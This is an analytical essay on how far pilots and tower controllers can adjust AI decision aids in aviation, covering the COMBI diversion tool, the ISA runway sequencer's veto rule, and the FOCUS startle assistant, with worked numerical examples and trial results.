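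Ten minutes can matter a great deal late in a flight. The Ryanair 737 that landed at Manchester had a final reserve of 1,101 kg of fuel, enough for 30 minutes. Ten minutes of flying at that rate would use 367 kg, a third of the reserve.

Most of the time saved comes from the software collecting the data and comparing the airports, which it could also do with fixed priorities. Setting priorities with the triangle adds a step, and a crew that spends two minutes discussing whether comfort or profitability should come first loses part of that time. If the software applied a sensible default ranking before showing the options, a busy crew could skip this step and change the default only if the results looked wrong.

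### Learning from pilots' preferences

Kirwan mentions that the developers were still adjusting COMBI's training so that its recommendations would fit pilots' expertise and preferences. The software learns from labelled examples (supervised learning). For instance, if experienced pilots consistently prefer an airport with two runways, a model could learn that preference without anyone writing a rule for it.

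But this kind of training can interfere with the triangle. If the pilots who supplied the examples tended to favour passenger comfort, the model would learn to recommend comfortable airports whatever the crew's priorities. A crew that ranked comfort first would then be adding its preference to one already built in, and a crew that ranked profitability first might still get comfortable, expensive airports. The developers would need to train a separate model for each aim, or ask the pilots who label the examples to judge one aim at a time, so that only the crew's ranking decides how the aims trade off.

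Pilots may also avoid a good airport just because they have never flown there, and a model trained on their choices would pass that reluctance on to every crew. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* goes further and proposes personalized features for a future version. The developers would have to decide whose profile applies in a two-pilot cockpit, and both pilots would need to know that a colleague on another flight might see a different list in the same situation.

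### Weights in other diversion tools

DLR has tested a diversion app whose settings are closer to the numbers pilots work with. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues put seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion Airbus A320 simulator. Shortly after take-off, the flaps jammed before fully retracting, so the aircraft burned more fuel and would need a longer runway. Bad weather at several airports made the diversion harder to plan.

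The app, which runs on a tablet beside each pilot, ranks airports by distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and the runway left after stopping. All four count equally by default, but the pilots can change the weights. The ranking uses a method called TOPSIS. It puts the four quantities on a common scale, applies the weights, and constructs two imaginary airports, one with the best value found on every criterion and one with the worst. Each real airport then gets a score of

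*C* = *d*₋ ÷ (*d*₊ + *d*₋)

where *d*₊ is its distance from the imaginary best airport and *d*₋ its distance from the worst. A score of 1 means that the airport is the best on everything. Raising the weight on crosswind stretches the scale in that direction, so differences in crosswind count for more.

Pilots rated the app favourably, found its pages intuitive and considered it important to be able to understand the ranking. The 12 who filled in the workload questionnaire reported an average workload of 7.41 on a scale from 0 to 100. The failure was not urgent, though, and all the pilots were volunteers. The researchers wanted to learn whether equal weights matched the way pilots reason, but they reported results on workload and opinions of the app, not on how pilots reason.

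The two tablets were not synchronized, so one pilot could double the weight on distance while the other left all the weights equal. They would then be discussing different rankings of the same airports. If they noticed, the difference might be useful because it would show that the choice depended on the weights. Otherwise, each might think the other had misread the screen. COMBI has the same problem if both pilots can change the ranking, and the simplest solution is to show one shared setting on both sides of the cockpit.

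Changing the weights also does not help when the designer has left out an aim. In Paul and colleagues' online study of an earlier DLR prototype, 13 of the 14 pilots said that its filter for the airline's own airports did not cover their operational needs. They wanted to filter by maintenance, medical care, ground handling and whether the airport had a second independent runway in case one closed. COMBI includes some of these, but it bundles them into broad aims, so a pilot cannot prioritize maintenance on its own.

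*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, describes a NASA test of a ground station from which one operator could follow up to 30 aircraft and help those in trouble. The operator chose one of 13 prepared procedures, such as the one for a medical emergency, and the software ranked airports using weights preset for that event. In the enhanced version, the operator could see the weights, change them and run the ranking again.

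In one example, a passenger needed urgent care. The software recommended Cheyenne, where the trauma centre was three nautical miles from the airport. The aircraft could reach Denver sooner, but the trauma centre there was further from the airport. An operator who thought landing early mattered more could raise the weight on arrival time. The display gave distances in nautical miles instead of abstract scores, so the operator could check the trade-off directly.

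Four dispatchers and two pilots each used both the enhanced station and a basic one. They liked having the weights, rating them 8.33 out of 9 for usefulness in diversion decisions. Their confidence in their chosen diversions averaged 7.83 with the enhanced station and 6.33 with the basic one, a statistically significant difference. However, the enhanced station also had electronic checklists and a table of the factors behind each recommendation, so the adjustable weights may not have caused the increase, and greater confidence does not prove that the decisions were better. The stations did not differ significantly in how acceptable participants found the software's own recommendations, and participants were reluctant to let the software decide for them.

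### When to ask for the priorities

All of these tools rank airports for the crew, who must then work backwards from a recommendation to see whether it makes sense. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested an alternative, continuous support, with 32 professional pilots. It helps the crew follow the situation as it develops without giving a recommendation, so they can reason forwards from the facts to a decision. The researchers also tested it with recommendations added.

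Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when it came with recommendations. But the forward reasoning could also be disrupted. Based on the pilots' comments, the researchers suggested that designers focus more on helping crews gather information quickly and less on recommending an answer.

The finding raises doubts about having COMBI ask the crew to rank its aims before showing it any options. A pilot can prefer comfort, then change that view on learning that the comfortable airport will strand the aircraft for a day. If the crew first sees which airports are available and how they differ, it can set its priorities knowing what it would give up. COMBI's scores make this possible as long as the crew can rank the aims again.

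Tools that monitor the situation throughout the flight would suit that order of work. DLR has built an interface for an assistant that monitors the weather along the route and at the destination, gives updates and suggests alternates. Ternus (2024) tested it with 18 pilots in an A320 simulator and found that they were willing to use it. DLR has also assessed the assistant from JARVIS, another EU-funded project. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a trial that examined the assistant's effect on situational awareness, workload and decision-making across three phases of flight. A similar trial, in which half the crews could change the priorities and half could not, could establish whether COMBI's triangle helps.

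### What the crew knows and what it may get wrong

The best argument for giving the crew this setting is that the software lacks some relevant information. COMBI has the passenger list and the weather, but no data on whether the captain slept badly or the first officer has a headache. The crew is therefore best placed to set this priority, and by ranking cognitive comfort first, it can ask for an easier plan without explaining why.

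Much of what crews know is factual and can't be expressed as a priority. A captain may have heard, for example, that the ground staff at an airport are on strike. Lowering the rank of profitability or comfort won't give the software that information, and it could push suitable airports down the list. The crew needs a way to correct the airport's entry or exclude the airport. If the triangle is the only control, pilots will be tempted to keep moving the selection until the unwanted airport disappears, and the ranking will then no longer reflect their priorities.

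Cognitive comfort also makes it harder to claim that the three aims are unrelated to safety. A tired crew flying a demanding approach to an unfamiliar airport is more likely to make a mistake, even with enough fuel and a long enough runway, but COMBI's safety bar would stay at 100%. A mistaken ranking could therefore do the most harm when it involves cognitive comfort, the aim that the pilots found hardest to understand. Designers could reduce the risk by making a maximum workload one of the safety limits and letting the crew set priorities only below it, but they would first need a reliable way to predict workload.

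Commercial pressure could also distort the ranking. An airline could tell its crews to keep profitability first, just as it gives them a cost index to enter. Even without an instruction, a captain might hesitate to put profitability last if managers could look up the setting after an expensive diversion. The trials of COMBI were unlikely to detect this, since pilots in a simulator do not have to justify the cost of a diversion.

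The fixed safety conditions keep such pressure from sending an aircraft to an airport that it cannot safely use, but they do not protect the margin above the minimum. If an aircraft would land with 35 minutes of fuel left at one airport and 60 at a more expensive one, a ranking that favours profitability will tend to place the first higher. Crews have always been free to choose the first airport, but previously they would have looked at the fuel figures when doing so. Now they may make that choice without looking at the figures, by choosing a corner of a triangle to set their priorities.

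An airline that adopts such a tool could keep records of the ranking for safety investigations and bar managers from using them to judge individual captains. The designer can help by always including one option that ignores the ranking, such as the airport with the most fuel left on arrival. If a pilot has misread a label or yielded to pressure, that airport will still be on the screen, and both pilots can see what they give up by following the chosen priority.

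## Deciding what a tower controller may change in a runway sequence

If a crew using COMBI misjudges its priorities, only that flight gets a worse diversion. ISA's sequence covers every aircraft about to use the runway, and the tower controller cannot change the goals ISA uses to choose it. Whether that limit makes sense depends on how ISA chooses a sequence and what happens to the aircraft if the controller does not respond.

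### From a predicted landing to a number on a strip

ISA first predicts when each arriving aircraft will land. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) describes a trained model that predicts the number of seconds left until landing from the aircraft's characteristics, position and speed. The developers trained one version for each runway direction at Alicante airport in Spain, using about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures.

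A second program, which uses no machine learning, puts the arrivals and departures in order. It combines the predicted landing times with taxi times, take-off slots and the turbulence that each type of aircraft leaves behind. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, explain that the program looks for the order in which the last flight on the list takes off or lands as early as possible. Controllers at Alicante supplied the information used to set the constraints that every order must meet.

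The result appears as a magenta number on each aircraft's electronic strip. ISA receives new positions every second, so the order can change when an arrival speeds up or when a departing aircraft starts its engines. The affected numbers then blink, and a box and an arrow mark the aircraft that has moved.

A line of text explains the change. In the version Venditti and colleagues describe, the line gives the time the aircraft should use the runway and, after a swap, the call sign of the new number one. An example in Stroeve and colleagues instead gives the cause, which is that BAW412 is approaching too fast. The cause is more useful, because a controller who knows it can keep the original order by asking the aircraft to slow down. Clicking the number brings up the underlying data, but the designers allow up to a minute to read them, so this suits quiet periods.

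### An arrival 20 knots too fast

A small example shows how little it takes to change the order. An arrival that is *d* nautical miles from the runway and flying at *v* knots over the ground will land in

*t* = 3600 × *d* ÷ *v* seconds

At 6 nautical miles and 140 knots, that is 154 seconds. Suppose a waiting departure needs 140 seconds to line up, take off and leave the runway free. It fits in front of the arrival with 14 seconds to spare. At 160 knots the arrival would land in 135 seconds, the departure would be 5 seconds short, and ISA would put the arrival first. (Real aircraft slow down on the approach, which is one reason for using a trained model instead of this formula.)

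If the controller slows the arrival to 150 knots, it will need 144 seconds and the departure fits again, with 4 seconds to spare. The order changes at about 154 knots. If an arrival's speed varies around that figure, the strips could switch back and forth, so a sequencing tool also needs a rule that keeps the current order unless the new one is better by some margin. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF lists stable sequences among the features of its runway sequencer, which can find the best order in half a second.

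### What happens when the controller does nothing

Kirwan writes that ISA implements a new runway sequence unless the controller objects. Readers could take this to mean that the software clears aircraft to land or take off.

Stroeve and colleagues explain that when ISA changes the runway sequence, the sequence numbers on the strips blink for ten seconds, and then the new order stays. The controller still gives every clearance by voice, so if ISA moves a KLM departure from second place to third, the crew hears nothing until the controller speaks to them.

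ISA can change the list without a response from the controller, but no aircraft may take off or land without the controller's approval. To reject a change, the controller selects the aircraft that should go first and clears it by voice, and ISA renumbers the strips to match. The controller can still do this after the ten-second veto period, but the blinking that serves as a reminder of the change will have stopped.

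| Action | What the controller can do with ISA |
|---|---|
| Accept a new order | Clear the aircraft in that order |
| Reject it or resequence by hand | Select a different aircraft and clear it by voice; ISA renumbers the strips |
| Deal with the cause | Ask a fast arrival to slow down, for example |
| Add an unannounced aircraft | Create its strip by hand and fit it into the order |
| Switch off | Turn off the sequence recommendations |
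| Change what ISA optimizes | Not possible |
| Change the time between flights | Published accounts disagree |

After a controller rejects a suggestion, ISA may suggest undoing the controller's choice. One of the developers' test objectives was for ISA to detect when a controller's sequence may be suboptimal and suggest one that better meets ISA's aim.

### Why the parameters might be locked

No source explains why ISA's parameters are locked, so the four reasons below are inferences, based partly on facts from the developers.

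Controllers have very little time. Kirwan gives this as the reason for keeping ISA's explanations to one line, but does not apply it to the settings. Lack of time is a good argument against a menu that opens while the numbers are blinking, but a much weaker one against a setting that the controller chooses at the start of a shift or in a quiet ten minutes before a known rush.

A second possible reason is that the order is shared, so a setting would affect every aircraft in it and could outlast the shift. Stroeve and colleagues raise the related concern that tailoring ISA's advice to individuals could affect teamwork and training if controllers ended up "calibrating" risk in different ways. But controllers already change the shared order whenever they override the tool. A setting differs because it persists, and a designer can limit that by showing the setting on every screen and cancelling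 it at the end of the shift. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, had already concluded that the handover checklist needs a short briefing on ISA. That briefing could include any active settings.

The most serious reason is that the required separation between aircraft is a safety limit. SINTEF's sequencer treats it as a constraint that every order must satisfy. Published accounts of ISA conflict. Kirwan reports that controllers cannot modify the parameters, but Venditti and colleagues, including Kirwan, list a time separation between consecutive flights with a preset value that is "also adjustable by the user". The "user" may be whoever installs the tool, or the design may have changed between the two accounts.

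Anyone writing a specification would have to resolve that conflict, because changing the number by 10 or 15 seconds can change which aircraft goes first. In the earlier example, adding 15 seconds to the departure's 140 seconds would put the arrival first even at 140 knots. Removing 10 seconds would put the departure first even with the arrival flying at 160 knots, but with only 5 seconds to spare. If the arrival then reached the runway 10 seconds earlier than predicted, it would have to go around.

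The safest arrangement is to split the number in two:

Required gap = fixed minimum + buffer, with the buffer never below a set floor

The separation rules set the minimum spacing between aircraft, and the airport's safety assessment sets a lower limit on the buffer added to it. A controller could raise the buffer when the wind is unusual or crews are slow to respond, and later lower it back to that limit. Raising the buffer can cause delays but cannot put two aircraft closer together.

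Controllers may well want to reduce the buffer. In the trials they found ISA somewhat conservative and sometimes inefficient, which suggests that they would often have fitted in a departure that the tool held back. Using the override in those cases is better than reducing the buffer, because a controller who clears one departure into a tight gap has looked at both aircraft. A smaller buffer would apply to every pair for the rest of the shift, including pairs that nobody had checked.

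The developers trained the landing model on simulations of approaches to Alicante, so nobody should expect it to work at another airport or with traffic unlike the examples. This is a good reason not to let controllers change the model's internal values. That reason does not apply to the program that sets the runway order, which takes the predicted landing times as given. A preference for departures would change which sequence the program chooses without changing those predictions.

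The model's narrow training is a reason to let controllers adjust the buffer. Stroeve and colleagues list abnormal wind and military aircraft among the conditions in which its predictions may be less reliable, and recommend showing controllers how certain ISA's predictions are. A controller who sees that the predictions have become less certain needs some way to respond, and raising the buffer would be simpler than checking each proposal by hand.

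### Local events and a setting that could be unlocked

Like a crew diverting a flight, a controller often needs to correct the tool's information rather than its priorities. Kirwan and colleagues found that when a flying school starts training flights without notice, the aircraft appear on the radar but have no electronic strips and no place in ISA's sequence, so the controller has to create the strips and fit the aircraft in. They recommended a function that would automatically place manually added strips in the sequence.

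ISA's other inputs include take-off slots, parking stands, runway status and a marker for emergency flights. If controllers can correct these, they can deal with many local events without access to the parameters. For an ambulance flight, for example, setting the right marker matters more than having a general rule about departures.

Some local preferences are real preferences, though, and ISA's aim allows for them. Suppose three arrivals will land 154, 354 and 554 seconds from now, and each needs 50 seconds to leave the runway. A departure that needs 140 seconds is ready and could go before the first arrival or in either gap between arrivals.

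| Position of the departure | Start of its runway time | Time when the last flight lands or takes off |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first arrival | 0 seconds | 554 seconds |
| Between the first and second | 204 seconds | 554 seconds |
| Between the second and third | 404 seconds | 554 seconds |
| After the third | 604 seconds | 744 seconds |

If ISA ranks orders only by how early the whole list finishes, the first three tie, even though the departure waits more than six minutes longer in the third than in the first. The program needs another rule to break the tie. A controller with a crowded taxiway would choose the first order, while one whose departing crew has just asked for a few more minutes would choose the second or third.

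That tie-break would be a good first setting to unlock. It would only choose among sequences that meet every separation limit and finish at the same time, so a setting left on by mistake could make some aircraft wait longer but could not break a separation limit or make the whole sequence finish later. The controller could set it to favour departures for half an hour, after which the setting would expire.

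A stronger preference for departures, one that accepts a later finish, would need more care because an aircraft on final approach cannot wait in a queue. If no gap between arrivals is large enough for a departure, the tower can favour departures only if approach controllers, who handle arrivals before the tower does, space them further apart.

### The arrows that some controllers missed

An assistant that treats silence as acceptance relies on controllers noticing its proposals. In the first round of ISA trials, some participants missed the arrows that showed a change of sequence. Kirwan and colleagues did not report how many, but concluded that the arrows might need to be easier to see.

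The developers then improved the display and tested a final prototype in eight sessions with tower controllers in a full tower simulator. Controllers appreciated the clear explanations and found ISA useful as an extra safety net that could reveal conflicts early. Even so, the researchers again recommended making sequence changes more visible. They also recommended adding optional sounds for critical warnings, giving explanations earlier, and reducing the delay before the sequence updates.

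Timing makes the problem worse, because Venditti and colleagues allow just under ten seconds for reading the short explanation, about as long as the numbers blink. A controller who watches a landing aircraft through the window for six seconds has about four left, or less if the explanation arrives late. Kirwan's requirements include giving people information early enough to weigh it before acting. Whether ISA does this depends heavily on where the controller was looking.

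ISA also cannot tell whether a controller who does nothing has accepted the change or not seen it. A controller who missed the swap may clear the KLM departure because they still remember it as number two, and ISA would then renumber the strips as if they had deliberately rejected the change. Counting acceptances and rejections would therefore be a poor way to measure how much controllers trust the tool.

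### Approval before or veto after

The main alternative is to keep the old order until the controller approves the new one. This can also be dangerous, because the old order may be out of date. If the arrival has sped up and the controller misses the proposed change, the strips will still show the departure going first, even though the gap has become too small.

Suppose controllers miss a share *m* of proposals and a share *q* of all proposals are right, whether or not anyone sees them. For every proposal made,

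wrong orders adopted unseen under veto = *m* × (1 − *q*)

right orders left out unseen under approval = *m* × *q*

In an invented example, controllers miss 10 of every 100 changes the tool proposes, and 95% of the missed changes are right. Missed changes take effect under the veto rule, which puts a wrong order on the strips 0.5 times on average, but not under the approval rule, which leaves an outdated order there 9.5 times. With these figures, the approval rule is better only if a wrong change does more than 19 times as much harm as an outdated order.

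The harm from a wrong decision depends on which aircraft ISA moves ahead. When ISA moves an arrival ahead of a departure, wrongly adopting the change usually delays the departure by a few minutes, but missing a correct change could put two aircraft too close together. When ISA moves a departure ahead of an arrival, wrongly adopting the change can force the arrival to go around, while keeping the old order only causes delay. In one scenario from Stroeve and colleagues' safety assessment, a distracted controller reads such a change off the strips and clears the departure too late.

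A designer could therefore use both rules. Changes that hold a departure back would take effect unless the controller objected, and changes that send a departure ahead of an arrival would need the controller to click to approve them. Controllers would have to learn which changes need a response, so the two kinds should look different on the flight strip. The extra clicks would come mostly in busy periods, and a controller who gets used to clicking may approve changes without checking them.

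The ISA trials cannot settle the choice between the rules, because Stroeve and colleagues describe only a version in which the new order stays by default. A fair comparison would give the same controllers similar traffic under each rule, include some wrong proposals, and record the clearances that followed and what the controllers noticed. Counting accepted proposals would favour the veto rule, because proposals that nobody saw would count as accepted under it.

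### Settings for supervisors

A runway sequence can also reflect preferences set above the level of the individual controller. Frequentis (2024) describes its Integrated Arrival/Departure Manager, a commercial planning tool that gives supervisors and controllers in the tower and approach units a shared screen. The tool recommends traffic patterns, and the two teams can assess the traffic together, divide it among the runways and adjust each runway's arrival and departure rates. This is the manufacturer's description of what the product allows, and it does not show how well the settings work in practice.

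An arrival rate is a convenient way to express a preference for departures. If 24 arrivals an hour land at even intervals, they are 150 seconds apart. In the earlier example, a departure needed 190 seconds between two arrivals (50 for the first arrival to leave the runway and 140 for the take-off), so no departure would fit. Reducing the rate to 18 an hour spaces the arrivals 200 seconds apart and leaves room for one departure in every gap.

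The change means six fewer landings each hour, and waiting aircraft burn fuel in the air. A tower controller with a full taxiway sees the benefit of the change but only some of its drawbacks. It makes sense for a supervisor to agree the rate with the approach unit, while the tower controller keeps the tie-break and the right to raise the buffer.

The division would also help with time pressure, because a supervisor can plan half an hour ahead without having to decide on each blinking number. The controller would need to know that the rate had changed, because a sequence that suddenly favours departures could otherwise look like a fault.

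### Learning how a controller works

Some controllers in the ISA trials were dissatisfied that the tool did not adapt to how they worked. An assistant could learn a controller's preferences from past decisions, so the controller would not have to set them. Stroeve and colleagues list this as an option for improving efficiency, but warn that it could make ISA less useful for safety and increase liability risks for controllers and their employer.

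MAHALO, an EU project on AI for air traffic control, studied advice matched to how individual controllers solve conflicts between aircraft. Its simulations with controllers used SectorX, a traffic simulator from TU Delft, according to the *Project Deliverables*. Personalised advice suits en-route conflicts better than runway sequences. En route, one controller may prefer to turn an aircraft and another to change its altitude, and both solutions can be safe. In a runway sequence, following a controller's personal style could mean accepting smaller gaps between aircraft, which affects risk.

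*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* offers design guidance in four areas, which are personalization, the design of the AI itself, transparency and the interface. Its recommendations draw on experiments, workshops and controllers' feedback. A tower would also need a rule about handovers. If ISA learned one controller's habits and a colleague took over, the runway sequence could change even though no aircraft had done anything different. Learning a common style for the whole tower would avoid this, but it would satisfy each controller less.

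Getting enough training data would be another obstacle. In CORDIS's *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*, Stefano Bonelli of the consultancy Deep Blue says that training an AI for such a complex job would take vast amounts of data. ISA's landing model needed about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic. If a model needed as many hours to learn one controller's style, a controller who spent five hours a day at the runway position would take 200 working days to provide them.

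A model trained on ISA's own records would learn to treat every unnoticed change as one the controller approved, because the records contain the ambiguity described above. The developers would first have to collect decisions that controllers had actively confirmed, and remove those that used gaps smaller than the tool allows. Otherwise the tool could gradually learn to reduce its own safety buffer.

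### Changing who does the work

Other projects change how tasks are divided between the controller and the assistant, but not the assistant's aims. Causse and colleagues describe CODA, an assistant for controllers who handle aircraft en route. It estimates the controller's workload, stress, vigilance and fatigue from brain activity, skin conductance and pulse. A decision tree combines these estimates with current and predicted traffic to select one of three modes: no automation, partial delegation of tasks, or full delegation. The assistant can then manage non-critical aircraft by itself, while a screen shows which flights the controller is handling and which the assistant is handling.

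Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues, who work on CODA, present this kind of adaptive automation as a way to cope with changing demand while controllers stay engaged and keep their authority. Automatic switching could work against that aim, because a controller near overload would have to keep track of a new division of work when they have the least attention to spare. A useful setting would let the controller specify in advance which aircraft the machine may never take, so they would not have to decide during the busy period.

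Early results are encouraging. IPTC-UPM, a research centre in Madrid, reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and positive feedback from controllers on how tasks were shared. The results come from a workshop, a small simulation and a larger exercise with controllers, which took the concept from the first to the second step of the nine-step maturity scale, whereas ISA had completed the fifth. Because the concept has reached only the second step, and with en-route traffic, it gives little guidance on how a tower should divide runway tasks.

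TRUSTY concentrates on explanation. It is a project on remote towers, where controllers use cameras and sensors to manage an airport from another location. Its assistant warns them about dangers such as windshear or an aircraft entering the runway by mistake, and marks the relevant area on the screen. CORDIS's *Trustworthy AI gives remote digital towers a boost* describes the aim as making opaque systems transparent. Transparency helps controllers decide whether to believe a warning, but does not let them change what triggers it. If a warning goes off too often at one airport, for instance because of a service road beside the runway, controllers would need a supervised way to adjust the threshold.

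Wilder reports in *NoamAI Launches Artificial Intelligence ATC Assistant* that the startup NoamAI presented a tower tool in May 2025. The tool combines radar, aircraft positions and controllers' radio messages to make predictions in real time. In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that no AI-based system was in operational use in control rooms or cockpits, except for less critical tasks such as weather prediction. ISA had not gone into operation at Alicante, and they concluded that it needed further changes before being tested in a working tower.

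## Deciding what a pilot may change in the first seconds of an emergency

A tower controller who misses ISA's veto period can still change the runway order afterwards. But a pilot whose autopilot disconnects when lightning strikes on final approach may have only about ten seconds to get the aircraft under control, and may be unable to think clearly for part of that time. FOCUS, the HAIKU assistant for startled pilots, has no settings that change its aims during the emergency. This is sensible for roughly the first half-minute, but the reasons for it do not apply to settings chosen before the flight. They also make a good off switch more important.

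### Startle and the height it costs

Startle is a protective reflex set off by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* that the eyes can close within 53 milliseconds, while heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance rise. Surprise is an emotion that arises when events don't match expectations. It tends to slow the heart, and the person may need to reassess the situation before responding.

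In a cockpit, startle almost always comes with surprise, but surprise can occur alone, for example when the autopilot does something unexpected. Masson (2026), in *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, describes reactions ranging from freezing to overreacting at the controls, and links startle and surprise to many cases in which crews lost control of an aircraft.

The disruption that FOCUS is meant to shorten, usually about 20 seconds, also costs height:

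height lost (feet) = rate of descent (feet per minute) × seconds ÷ 60

At 3,000 feet a minute, 20 seconds costs 1,000 feet, which an aircraft on final approach may not have.

The time a startled person takes to recover varies widely with the task. In the experiments that Sharma and colleagues review, people following a moving target did worse for the first 2 seconds and were back to normal within 10, but people matching images did worse for up to 31 seconds. An aircraft descending at 3,000 feet per minute loses 100 feet in 2 seconds and 1,550 feet in 31. A startled pilot may therefore be able to steady the aircraft well before being able to diagnose what is wrong with it. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a researcher who tested startled crews in a simulator advised concentrating training on the first 30 seconds.

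### How FOCUS directs the pilot's eyes

Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, in *FOCUS*, and *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* together give the following sequence.

1. Sensors measure signals such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and a trained classifier judges whether the pilot is startled. The pilot can also start the assistant by hand.

2. An icon appears on the main displays for half a second to show that help has started.

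3. Green light around the screens and in the cockpit brightens and dims every ten seconds to pace the pilot's breathing. A wristband vibrates 60 times a minute to imitate a calm heartbeat.

4. The software uses flight data and the standard procedure for the event to work out which instruments need attention. An eye tracker shows which ones the pilot is looking at.

5. If the pilot neglects an important reading, a coloured box appears around it and disappears once the pilot looks there. A voice may also call out "vertical speed!", for example.

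6. The pilot turns FOCUS off after regaining control.

The software times the boxes by keeping a score for each reading. The score falls while the pilot looks elsewhere, at a rate that depends on how important the reading is and how fast it is changing. The software issues a caution when the score falls below one threshold and a warning when it falls below a second, lower threshold.

Suppose each score returns to 100 after a glance, with a caution at 60 and a warning at 30. In a steep descent, the score for vertical speed might fall by 10 points a second and the score for heading by 2. Vertical speed would get its first box after 4 seconds and a warning after 7, while heading would get no box for 20 seconds. If a pilot who disliked the boxes lowered the caution threshold to 40, the first box on vertical speed would appear 2 seconds later, and the aircraft would lose another 100 feet in that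 time.

The pilot can switch the breathing and attention aids on and off separately, but cannot tell FOCUS that it has misread the event or ask which instruments would matter under another plan.

### Detecting startle is the unproven step

In the first trial, the experimenters simulated the startle detection, so the trial tested the help given to pilots but not the startle classifier. In 2025, Causse and colleagues, who include several of FOCUS's developers, still described automatic detection as a future addition.

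Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on recordings from 34 people with no flying experience. The participants did several cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer until a 100-decibel noise startled them or a sudden change to the display surprised them. The best classifier distinguished startle from calm with 88.8% accuracy, and using skin conductance alone gave about 87%. Accuracy fell to 74.9% when a classifier had to separate startle, surprise and calm, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The study had only 17 samples of each state, and pilots who train for emergencies may react differently.

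False alarms could be a bigger problem in flight than these figures suggest, because startle is rare. An hour contains 1,200 three-second periods. If the classifier checked each one and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the calm ones, it would start FOCUS about 134 times an hour.

The designers could avoid most of these alarms by also requiring a sign of trouble from the aircraft, such as the autopilot disconnecting. Research on a similar tool supports this. Causse and colleagues describe the Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA), which compares a pilot's gaze with that of 16 experienced pilots and gives an alert such as "check speed" when the pilot neglects an instrument. Other researchers later added flight data to the trigger for this kind of alert. This substantially reduced unnecessary alerts while still catching poor monitoring.

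### Five pilots, then twelve

In the first trial, five professional pilots each flew an Airbus A320 simulator alone after about 20 minutes of practice with FOCUS. In one scenario, lightning struck on final approach with a bang and a flash, and electrical faults disconnected the automation. In the other, cargo broke loose just after take-off and the nose pitched up sharply. Only three pilots had time to fly this second scenario.

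The lightning strike startled and surprised the pilots, as intended. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated it 7.0 for startle and 7.6 for surprise on average, compared with 3.7 and 5 for the cargo shift.

The pilots liked the help with attention and rated its usefulness at 3.85 out of 5. One had missed a change in speed and was glad that FOCUS highlighted it. Another would have checked the same instruments anyway but thought the cues saved time. They were less sure that FOCUS achieved its main purpose, reducing the effects of startle. Some found it hard to follow the breathing light while dealing with the failures, and nobody noticed the wristband during the exercise.

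The eye tracker also sometimes failed to register that pilots were looking at the heading or at their alignment with the runway, so FOCUS kept the red boxes on. Pilots had no quick way to correct the error, and as more boxes appeared, they became unsure which instrument to check first.

A tablet beside the pilot showed the pilot's heart rate, the awareness score and an explanation of what FOCUS was doing. One pilot watched the heart rate at first but stopped when the assistance began. The others said they did not look at the tablet during the exercises, as they had no attention to spare for it.

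Twelve pilots took part in the second trial, which used a revised version of FOCUS that included the voice callouts. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports one broad finding from the two trials, that FOCUS helped startled pilots quickly regain awareness and control. It gives no measurements, and the changes tested in the second trial were still being analyzed.

The published results do not compare pilots with and without FOCUS, so they cannot show how much the tool contributed to the recovery. FETA's mixed results are a reason for caution. In a test with five professional pilots, FETA drew their eyes to the right instruments and tended to improve awareness and heading accuracy in harder landings, but it slightly increased workload and speed errors in easier ones.

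### Do the reasons for limiting steering hold up?

The argument against letting pilots adjust the tool in an emergency is that time is short, their judgement is impaired, changing settings distracts them from flying, and untested settings may work badly.

A failure caused by a lightning strike at 1,000 feet leaves the pilot little time, but the same failure in cruise may leave much more. An aircraft descending from 35,000 feet at 3,000 feet a minute would take almost 12 minutes to reach the ground. Whether time is short therefore depends on the aircraft's height and how quickly the situation is getting worse, so a designer cannot assume that every event the manual calls an emergency leaves little time.

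Impaired judgement is a good reason to delay a choice, but the impairment passes and varies in strength. Even in the lightning scenario, the pilots' ratings of their own startle differed widely. Impaired judgement also complicates the case for locking the settings but keeping the off switch, because a pilot who cannot judge a setting may also misjudge whether to turn the tool off. The off switch is still easier to justify because it takes one action and leaves the pilot with a cockpit they already know how to use, whereas a new setting produces cues they must interpret.

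The claim about attention has the best evidence. If pilots cannot spare the attention to look at an explanation or follow a pulsing light, they will not compare thresholds on a menu. However, the trials tested a tablet at the side of the cockpit. A single button on the controls would take less attention, but nobody has published a test of one that changes FOCUS's goal.

FOCUS's developers planned to ask pilots in the second trial whether they wanted to change parameters during an event. The pilots' answers would be useful, but in a debriefing they may ask for controls they could not use while startled.

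An assistant could also adjust itself without taking any of the pilot's attention. Causse and colleagues describe AdaptiveCoPilot, which estimates workload from brain activity and changes how it presents guidance. Eight licensed pilots tried it in a virtual cockpit. With adapted guidance, they finished sooner and spent more of the time in a good state for memory and perception than with unadapted or randomly chosen guidance. But they were doing preflight procedures, so the results are a poor guide to emergencies. A startled pilot may do better with a cue that looks and sounds exactly as it did in training.

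Letting pilots adjust the tool freely could be dangerous because they might use settings nobody has tested. If a pilot could give each of eight instruments one of five levels of importance, the tool would have 5⁸ = 390,625 versions, far too many to try in a simulator. Offering three fixed versions instead would be practical to test. Locking the tool to a single version doesn't make that version safe, as the stuck red boxes showed.

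Together, the four claims justify locking the tool's aims until the aircraft is steady. Pilots could still reasonably change some settings on the ground, when they have time to think and have practised with the result. For example, they could adjust the volume of the callouts, replace the red that pilots found too strong with a less alarming colour, or leave out the breathing light.

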